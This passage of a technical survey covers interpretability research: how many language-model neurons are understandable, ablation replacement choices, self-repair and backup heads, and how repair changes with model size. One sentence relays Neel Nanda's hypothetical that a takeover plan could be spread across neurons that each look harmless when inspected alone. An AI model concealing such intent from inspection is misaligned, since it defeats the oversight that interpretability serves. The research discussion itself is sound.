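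A description can also be accurate about when a part is active but miss what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes "John" more likely both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

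### How many neurons remain unexplained?

Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons in modern language models are understandable. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied, even by its most generous measure.

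thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. The models, tools and criteria all differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison on GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%. Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which is small next to the change. The criterion matters more, and Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one meaning.

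Even if the estimates are right, a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, would have 40,000 to 80,000 poles (2% to 4%) that nobody understands. But the estimates should make people slower to call those poles noise. Polysemanticity is the property of responding to several unrelated things, and Cammarata writes that it "is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". He describes a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. These looked unrelated until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" again.

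Shone and Dunlap support part of this with a different method. They examined what each neuron contributes to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have different functions at different times. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

A neuron with one main job may have other effects. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. A neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so this does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. When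 a model simulated neurons' strong activations from written descriptions, the simulations undid 73% of the ablation damage that a simulation could have undone. The researchers concede that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so a full explanation of a single prediction would have to cover far more neurons in the larger model. This does not test the 90% estimate, which is about how many jobs each neuron has. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study for that.

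Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also doubts that describing neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks, though neither would look suspicious when examined alone.

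## What does switching one part off show?

Researchers test whether a model needs a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with another value. The result depends on both the component and the replacement value, and a badly chosen replacement can cause most of the damage.

### How an ablation works

To ablate one attention head in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, a researcher would:

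1. Run the intact model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and record its probabilities for the next word.
2. Run the same sentence again, but when the calculation reaches the head, discard its output and write another value in its place. All later layers then compute from the altered residual stream.
3. Compare the two outputs, for example by KL divergence or by the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
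4. Repeat this on many sentences and average the results.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens ablation to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the abilities that disappear after damage to it. The analogy is imperfect because a network has no equivalent of missing tissue. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, an ablation has to write something in the component's place, and later layers will process it like any other value. There are five common choices:

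| Replacement | What the head outputs instead | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Nothing, not even the head's usual level |
| Mean | Its average output over many sentences | Its usual level |
| Resampling | Its output on another sentence, picked at random | A realistic value, but for the wrong sentence |
| Matched contrasting input | Its output on the same sentence with other names | Everything except the information about the names |
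| Optimal constant | The fixed value that does the least damage | Whatever level suits the rest of the model best |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation "total" because the replacement carries no information about the current input. Substituting the activation from a matched contrasting input is only a partial ablation. Later layers then receive something consistent with the rest of the sentence, but the test covers a narrower claim. A head that helps to establish that some name should come next would do the same thing whatever the names were, so substituting its activation from a sentence with different names could have no effect. Researchers also have to design matched inputs separately for each task, and for many behaviours no suitable pairs exist.

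### A neuron that always outputs about 5

Replacing a neuron's output in two different ways can give opposite results, as in this invented example. Suppose the output stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every input, and the model's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no" equals the output minus 2. On a typical input the output is 5, so the difference is 3 and the model answers "yes" with probability 95.3%.

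Zero ablation lowers the difference to −2 and the probability to 11.9%, giving a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, so the neuron looks indispensable. Mean ablation fixes the output at 5 and makes the neuron look useless. The intact model's probability only ranged from 94.8% to 95.7%, so no answer's probability changes by more than about half a percentage point.

Both results are correct. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes a component's average and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The model makes almost no use of this neuron's variation, but it relies on the constant level of 5. Deleting the neuron would therefore break the model unless the "minus 2" were also changed to "plus 3". *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) gives the general rule that fixing a neuron at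 a constant is the same as removing it and adjusting the biases, the fixed numbers that the next layer adds to its inputs.

A few activations in large language models are enormous and hardly depend on the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, at the layer where they first appear. The model's perplexity became infinite on all three text collections, and its average accuracy on five sets of questions fell to 36.75%. Setting the same activations to their means instead gave a perplexity between 5.5 and 8.6 and an accuracy of 68.94%, almost the same as in the intact model.

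Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found the same pattern in image models. These models process an image as a sequence of tokens, and some have a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. In the small version of DINOv3, zeroing the registers cut classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 62% when the researchers replaced the registers with their means, with random noise of the same mean and spread, or with registers from other images. So the model needs typical register values to classify well, but they don't have to come from the image it is classifying.

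Parodi and colleagues also checked that their mild replacements could detect dependence where it existed. When they replaced the token that summarises the whole image with its mean value, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories. Without that check, a harmless replacement would be poor evidence that a part has no function. They kept the model's weights fixed, so their tests don't show whether a model adapted to a new task would use the registers' content.

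Zero and mean ablation give similar results when a component's average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two on units that help models tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in five models whose average activations were near zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often not near zero.

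Replacing a unit's output with its mean isn't always milder than replacing it with zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that the mean did significantly more damage in an image classifier. The units in that network output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero was probably a more ordinary value for them than the mean. Some neurons have two common values, and their mean may be a value in between that they rarely take. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama therefore tried each neuron's most common value in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. The intact Mistral 7B model's top guess for the next token was right 60.1% of the time. With a random half of its attention neurons ablated, accuracy was 51.3% using each neuron's most common value, 49.7% using means, 48.0% using zeros, and between 18% and 27%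 using values taken from random inputs. The order changed in other models, so there is no simple rule for choosing the mildest value.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose finding the mildest constant by optimisation. In the notation used above for nonfunction, with $f(x)$ as the intact model's output and $f_{c\to a}(x)$ as the output when component $c$ takes the value $a$, the optimal constant is

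$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D\big(f(x)\,\|\,f_{c\to a}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The component's output is replaced with $a^*$, the single value that keeps the model's output closest to the original on average over the task's inputs. The component's importance is the average divergence that remains after this replacement. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. The value they find may not be quite the best one.

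Some researchers replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, because a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information the component was carrying, which is the effect they want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The false value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict what other components carry and produce activity that never occurred in training.

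Li and Janson illustrate the difference between removing a component's information and replacing it with wrong information. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and decides between them entirely from one component. Without that component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model is completely confident in the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite. A measure of the component's importance should use the 0.69-nat loss.

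Optimal ablation replaces a part's output with the constant that does the least damage. Zero and the mean are also constants, and resampling amounts to drawing constants at random, so no other total ablation does less damage on average. All of these methods remove all information about the input, so any extra damage the others do must come from spoofing, which means giving later layers false information. Optimal ablation may still spoof a little, because sometimes every possible constant would give them false information.

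Li and Janson compared the methods on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, ablating one at a time on the indirect object task:

| Replacement | Average damage (nats) | Optimal damage as a share of this, median component | Rank correlation with matched input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over matched inputs | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
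| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched contrasting input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

On average, zero ablation made a component look about 17 times as important as optimal ablation did. For the median component, at least two-thirds of the damage from zero, mean or resampling ablation came from spoofing. Optimal ablation's lowest figure in the table is expected, because it provably does no more damage than any other total ablation method. The proof doesn't cover ablation with matched inputs, which lets some information through, but optimal ablation did less damage than that too.

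The last column matters more for deciding which parts to drop. It shows how closely each method's ranking of the 156 components follows the ranking from matched inputs, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods. Zero ablation's ranking follows it least closely, so it would have different components at the bottom.

### What a large or small effect supports

Showing that a component matters requires ruling out that the replacement value caused the damage. A large effect is therefore good evidence under optimal ablation but much weaker evidence under zero ablation.

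For the claim that a component does nothing, the order reverses, and resampling gives stronger evidence than optimal ablation. A small effect under optimal ablation shows only that some fixed value can replace the component's output with little effect, and that value might be a constant the model relies on, such as 5. A small average KL divergence under resampling shows that most of the values the component ordinarily takes leave the model's output nearly unchanged, because KL divergence is never negative and so large effects can't cancel out in the average.

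The result of switching off a part holds only for the replacement, inputs and score used. For instance, an experiment might show that replacing a head's output with its output on another sentence of the same kind changes GPT-2 small's next-word probabilities by less than 0.001 nats on average on the indirect object task. This wouldn't show that the head does nothing, partly because later components can compensate for its absence, which is known as self-repair.

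### Removing a part and keeping only that part

Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary. Testing whether a circuit is sufficient means ablating everything else, and the two tests can give different results. If two neurons carry the same signal, either may be sufficient even though neither is necessary. Zeroing the neuron that always outputs 5 breaks the model, so it is necessary in that sense, but it could never produce the right answer alone because its output is the same for every input.

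The choice of replacement matters far more in a sufficiency test. *Through the Looking Glass* ablated the components that its method had linked to a prediction, with results of 81%, 74% and 75% for zero, mean and resampling ablation. When it kept only those components and replaced the rest, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The 33% is misleading because zeroing the rest also removes parts that lower the answer's logit, such as heads that suppress repeated words, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

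Li and Janson tested whether small sets of connections between components are sufficient for a task in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 such connections by their count. They searched for the best circuits of 1,000 connections for the indirect object task. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with optimal constants, the damage was 32% lower than with matched inputs, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

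That is reasonable, but the constants may contribute to the result. A constant is the same for every sentence, so it can't carry information about whether "Mary" or "John" is right, but it could make names in general more likely than other words. The result therefore shows that the other connections don't need to carry information about the sentence, but not that they can be left out altogether.

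### Do neurons with clear preferences matter more?

Morcos and colleagues based the finding described earlier, that easily interpreted neurons are no more important than others, on two measurements of each unit in three image classifiers. The first was a selectivity score,

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite category and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the others. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose.

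Ablating more selective units did not reliably do more damage. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In one that sorts small photographs into ten categories, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. For many highly selective units, ablation had almost no effect.

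However, Morcos and colleagues measured the loss over all categories, and a unit that matters only for cats can change that average very little when cats are one category among many. They also mostly compared units one at a time. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a later study that confirmed their result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when units were ablated cumulatively, presumably because several units carry the same information.

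Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* tested this by penalising selectivity during training, and found that networks didn't need it and sometimes performed better without it.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, zeroed groups of units in four well-known image classifiers and measured the effect on each category separately. They sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by how selective they were for a category and how active they were overall. They then zeroed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct category fell in the network's ranking. The most damaging group was consistently the one whose units were both selective and highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, zeroing this group made "bookcase" fall by nearly 300 places. Selectivity alone was a weak guide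 to the damage because it doesn't separate these units from selective ones that are rarely very active.

Hayne and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the category from each group's activity. Ablating some of the groups that gave the probes high accuracy had no effect on the network's own answers. These units were more active for other categories, so their activity could be used to tell that an image was not a bookcase, but the network didn't depend on them to recognise one. A successful probe is therefore not evidence that the network uses the information.

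The finding about highly active units is harder to interpret because it relies only on zero ablation. Setting a unit to zero changes its output more if the unit is usually very active, so some of the damage may come from losing its usual level, as with the neuron that outputs 5. Mean ablation would have separated that damage from the rest.

### One task or all of them?

A component that does nothing for one task may be vital for another. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that it had identified using mathematical word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% on those problems and by 60.2% on arithmetic, but by only 1.0% on general tasks. Mean ablation gave similar drops of 36.3%, 55.4% and 1.0%. Ablating five random heads made little difference to most tasks. Testing the five mathematical heads only on general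 tasks would have suggested that the model didn't need them.

Li and Subramani looked for the same kind of specialisation across six tasks, including addition, the indirect object task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each component mattered and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components kept in at least half of the examples. They made these estimates with two fast approximations, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to predict what would happen if a component took its value from an altered input.

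They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so they also zeroed a random set of the same size with the same mix of heads and MLPs. Their necessity score is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. For specificity, they compared the accuracy lost when they removed a task's own circuit with the average loss when they removed the other tasks' circuits. Because zero is an arbitrary value, they repeated all this with mean ablation:

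| Circuit made of | Method | Necessity, zero / mean | Specificity gap in points, zero / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Removing an EAP-IG circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks badly hurt performance on its own task, but removing another task's circuit hurt it almost as much, so these circuits are necessary for their tasks but not specific to them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, and Li and Subramani suspect that these do general work that every task needs. Removing a circuit of neurons did far more damage to its own task than to the others.

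The second ablation method changed none of these conclusions, so they are unlikely to be artefacts of setting values to zero. The evidence is still limited because the models were small and none of the tasks involved several steps or long answers.

The two approximations also picked different parts. Their circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A component's absence from one method's circuit is therefore weak evidence that the task does not need it, since the other method might have included it.

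An ablation may not change a model's performance much for reasons that have little to do with the components. Gemma 2 2B, for example, scored 51% on Boolean logic questions with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy much.

On the indirect object task, the same model's accuracy stayed at 100% when Li and Subramani ablated the 256 sparse autoencoder latents that recurred in at least half of the examples. When they ablated the top 10% of latents for each sentence separately, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, which means its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the right name differ from sentence to sentence.

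## Why can removing a part that matters leave the output unchanged?

Suppose a model's output is the larger of two numbers, A and B, and both are always 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1 because the other is still 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Ablating each part separately would therefore wrongly suggest that both can be deleted.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate and distinguish it from AND gates and ADDER gates. The last column of this table starts from a model in which both parts are already at zero and puts A back:

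| Output | Remove A | Remove both | Restore A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B (OR) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Smaller of A and B (AND) | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Sum of A and B (ADDER) | 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Most methods for finding circuits remove parts from an intact model, so they find one side of an OR gate at best. Restoring parts to a damaged model finds both sides of an OR gate but can miss parts of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend both removing and restoring parts.

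Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfect duplicates. But two parts that have different functions across all text can look like duplicates on one narrow task, which is how researchers first noticed the problem in a language model.

### Backup heads in the indirect object circuit

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three main steps:

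1. At the second "John", several attention heads detect that the name has appeared before and write its earlier position into the residual stream.
2. At the end of the sentence, four heads read this information and reduce the attention that later heads give to "John".
3. Three heads, which they named name movers, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

The three name movers write the answer, but when Wang and colleagues knocked them all out at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, then supplied the right name. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and the other two mostly copied "John".

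*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the knockout on its own sentences. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined contribution to it roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as ablating each head alone and adding up the effects.

Testing whether the circuit is sufficient would not have revealed the backups either. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup heads and without the two heads that lower the right answer's logit. Run alone, it came within 0.1 of the intact model's logit difference, while the full circuit of 26 heads was 0.46 away. They therefore added a completeness test, in which they knocked the same heads out of the circuit and the whole model and compared the results. The smaller circuit failed when they knocked out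 whole classes of heads. The full circuit passed that test, although a search for damaging sets of heads still found large gaps between the circuit and the model.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network cannot rely too much on any one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2, but backups can form without it.

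McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a part's importance. The total effect is the change in the output when a researcher replaces the part's value and lets all later parts recompute. The direct effect is the change when every other part instead keeps the value it had in the intact model. Ablation normally measures the total effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a part should also harm later parts that use its output.

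McGrath and colleagues gave a language model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect on the answer was smaller than the direct effect, which is the effect when later layers are held fixed. For example, when they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical serpent that grows new heads when one is cut off.

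Some late MLPs also changed after the ablation, lowering the logit of the most likely token less than they do in the intact model. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues describe both responses with a toy model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the ablated part and $f$ is a later part that depends on $x$.

- **Erasure.** The later part always cancels the earlier one, so $f=-x$. The output is 3 − 3 = 0 in the intact model and 0 + 0 = 0 after the ablation.
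- **Takeover.** The later part is 0 as long as $x$ has its normal value and 3 otherwise. The output is 3 + 0 = 3 before the ablation and 0 + 3 = 3 after it.

In both cases, ablating $x$ has a direct effect of −3 but a total effect of zero, so the total effect can't distinguish them. In the first case, $x$ has no net effect on the output because something always cancels its contribution, while in the second it produces the whole output.

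It's odd that a trained network would have backups, because nobody removes its layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a part, which would favour networks that can work without it, but they did not test this.

### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect outside narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads in several families of models on up to a million tokens of varied text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They measured self-repair as

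$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete, and the same head could have almost none on one token and more than full repair on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

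One cause is surprisingly mundane. It is layer normalisation, the step through which entropy neurons affect the output. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. With $S$ as the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ as the divisor after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

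For example, if the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing the head shrinks the divisor by 2%, the logit changes by about 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. It falls by about 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication. How often the divisor shrinks also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the tokens with resampling, 99% with means and 100% with zeros.

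They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the head's direct effect is $x$, but removing the head lowers the logit by only $0.3x$ because the subtraction disappears too. Usually a few such neurons accounted for much of the repair in the last MLP. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens.

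Rushing and Nanda suggest a broader explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Each layer may revise a running guess, and several heads could do the same job, with the earliest one usually doing it. If a researcher removes that head, the residual stream still contains the signal that triggered it, and a later head responds to that signal. The backup heads fit this account because they move names in the intact model on other text. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, seem not to fit, because the model doesn't appear to compensate for their removal.

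### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which researchers missed because deleting a part tests only one altered value of its signal. Ahmad et al. instead vary the strength of the signal gradually.

They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether a statement is true or false. The statements came in pairs that differ only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". They then set the core to values along a scale defined for each pair:

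$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the value the researcher writes into the neuron, $m$ is the average of the neuron's normal values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its normal value on the other statement minus its normal value on this one. The dose is $\lambda$. A dose of +1 leaves the model intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement.

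Suppose a neuron is at 3 on a true statement and at 1 on its false partner:

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Mean of the pair (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |
| 2.8, from some other true statement | +0.8 | −0.8 |

Zero ablation doesn't remove the neuron's signal in this example. On the true statement, it pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does, and on the false statement, it doubles the signal. If the normal values were 2.1 and 1.9, setting the neuron to zero on the true statement would be a dose of −20. Researchers who ablate with zeros, means or resampled values therefore apply a different dose to each input without choosing it.

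Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later part contributed to the verdict at each dose. Between −1 and +1, the contribution followed nearly a straight line:

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. They call a part with a positive $\gamma$ a relay, because it passes on the core's signal, and a part with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, the fitted line is $E = -0.39 - 0.40\lambda$. The neuron lowers the margin for the right verdict by 0.79 logits in the intact model, by 0.39 with the core neutralised, and by almost nothing with the core's signal inverted. Neutralising the core therefore produces what looks like 0.40 logits of repair, but the neuron's contribution changes at the same rate at every dose.

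Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these 68 were counterweights. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at those two doses, depending on the model. A slightly curved line would have predicted these values better, so "nearly straight" is an approximation. Beyond −1, the responses level off and the lines no longer fit.

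The magnitude of $\gamma$ also tends to be larger where the core's output weights align more closely with the later part's input weights (rank correlation 0.73). Researchers might therefore be able to guess which parts will respond before they ablate anything, though the weights did not predict the sign of the response.

### Opposition or takeover?

On the older reading, a backup part does little until another part fails, then takes over. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later part was opposing the core all along, and that ablating the core releases this opposition. A part that switches on after a failure should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise, while a part that was always opposing the core should change its response steadily as the ablation gets stronger. The measured responses change steadily, which is good evidence against a sudden switch. Gong and colleagues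 independently found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small respond more with each name mover head removed.

However, a steady response can also come from later heads gradually taking over. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the indirect object circuit by varying two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, is for the head known for copy suppression, which lowers the right name's logit in the intact model. The next steepest, −0.13, is for a backup head, but the backups together favoured the right name by 0.57 logits in Gong and colleagues' intact model. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the name movers contribute less, as would also happen in a gradual takeover. Opposition probably explains the copy-suppression head, while gradual takeover seems to describe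 the backups better.

The evidence is also narrow, because the main experiments cover one true/false question, answered in one word. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later directions because their output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so we can't infer much about models in general from the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays. They did not test whether the law explains the irregular repair that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

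Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's earlier estimate of 30%, because Rushing and Nanda removed a head's contribution, which tends to shrink the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced the core's signal with an opposite one, which need not shrink it.

### Do larger models repair less?

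Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the damage to a model reaches its output. They worked with the indirect object task and ablated retrieval heads, their term for heads that find the right name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. They account for the result with an identity:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the deficit, the direct contribution to the logit difference that the damaged heads no longer make. $R$ is the release, how much less the copy-suppression heads lower the right name's logit than before. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. $H$ is the harm, the observed fall in the logit difference. The identity holds by definition, because $N$ is whatever the other terms leave over, so only the sizes of the terms are informative.

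In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten most important retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. The release accounted for 0.32 of this, the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so.

Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order, repaired different amounts of the same damage. Pythia-410M fully recovered from a deficit of 0.5 logits and ended about 0.05 logits better than before. Pythia-12B, which has about 30 times as many parameters, was left with about 0.38 logits of the same deficit.

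A second experiment used 2,000 new sentences and larger deficits. Gupta and colleagues also repeated it with selected heads frozen, meaning that they held the heads at their outputs in the intact model so that they could not respond to the damage. A negative fall is an improvement:

| Model | Deficit (logits) | Fall in output | Share repaired | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with copy-suppression heads frozen too |
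|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, and the three larger ones repaired less than half. The larger models still have backup heads, and freezing those in the 12B model raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Without the freezing, however, the net contribution of its undamaged heads, excluding the copy-suppression heads, rose by only 0.07, so some heads may be increasing the harm while others reduce it. The harm can also exceed the deficit, because the deficit counts only the damaged heads' direct effect on the output, not their effect through later parts of the model.

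Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models tend to boost the right name too much in their middle layers and then correct this with copy suppression. In Pythia-410M, copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the intact model, so there is a lot of suppression to release. In Pythia-12B they lower it by only 0.2. However, this can't be the whole explanation, because the 1B and 1.4B models released almost no suppression in the second experiment and relied on other heads. In the 1B model, one head accounted for at least 90% of the helpful response.

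Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, a common way to compress models. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B. In another model family, OPT, it rose from 41% in the smallest model to 98% in the largest. When they instead removed a random half of the heads, repair showed no clear trend with model size.

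A small model's tolerance of damage is therefore weak evidence that a large model will tolerate the same damage. But the result comes from one task with template sentences and one trained model of each size, so it doesn't establish how quickly repair declines as models grow or whether it declines for other abilities.

### Tests that reveal hidden importance

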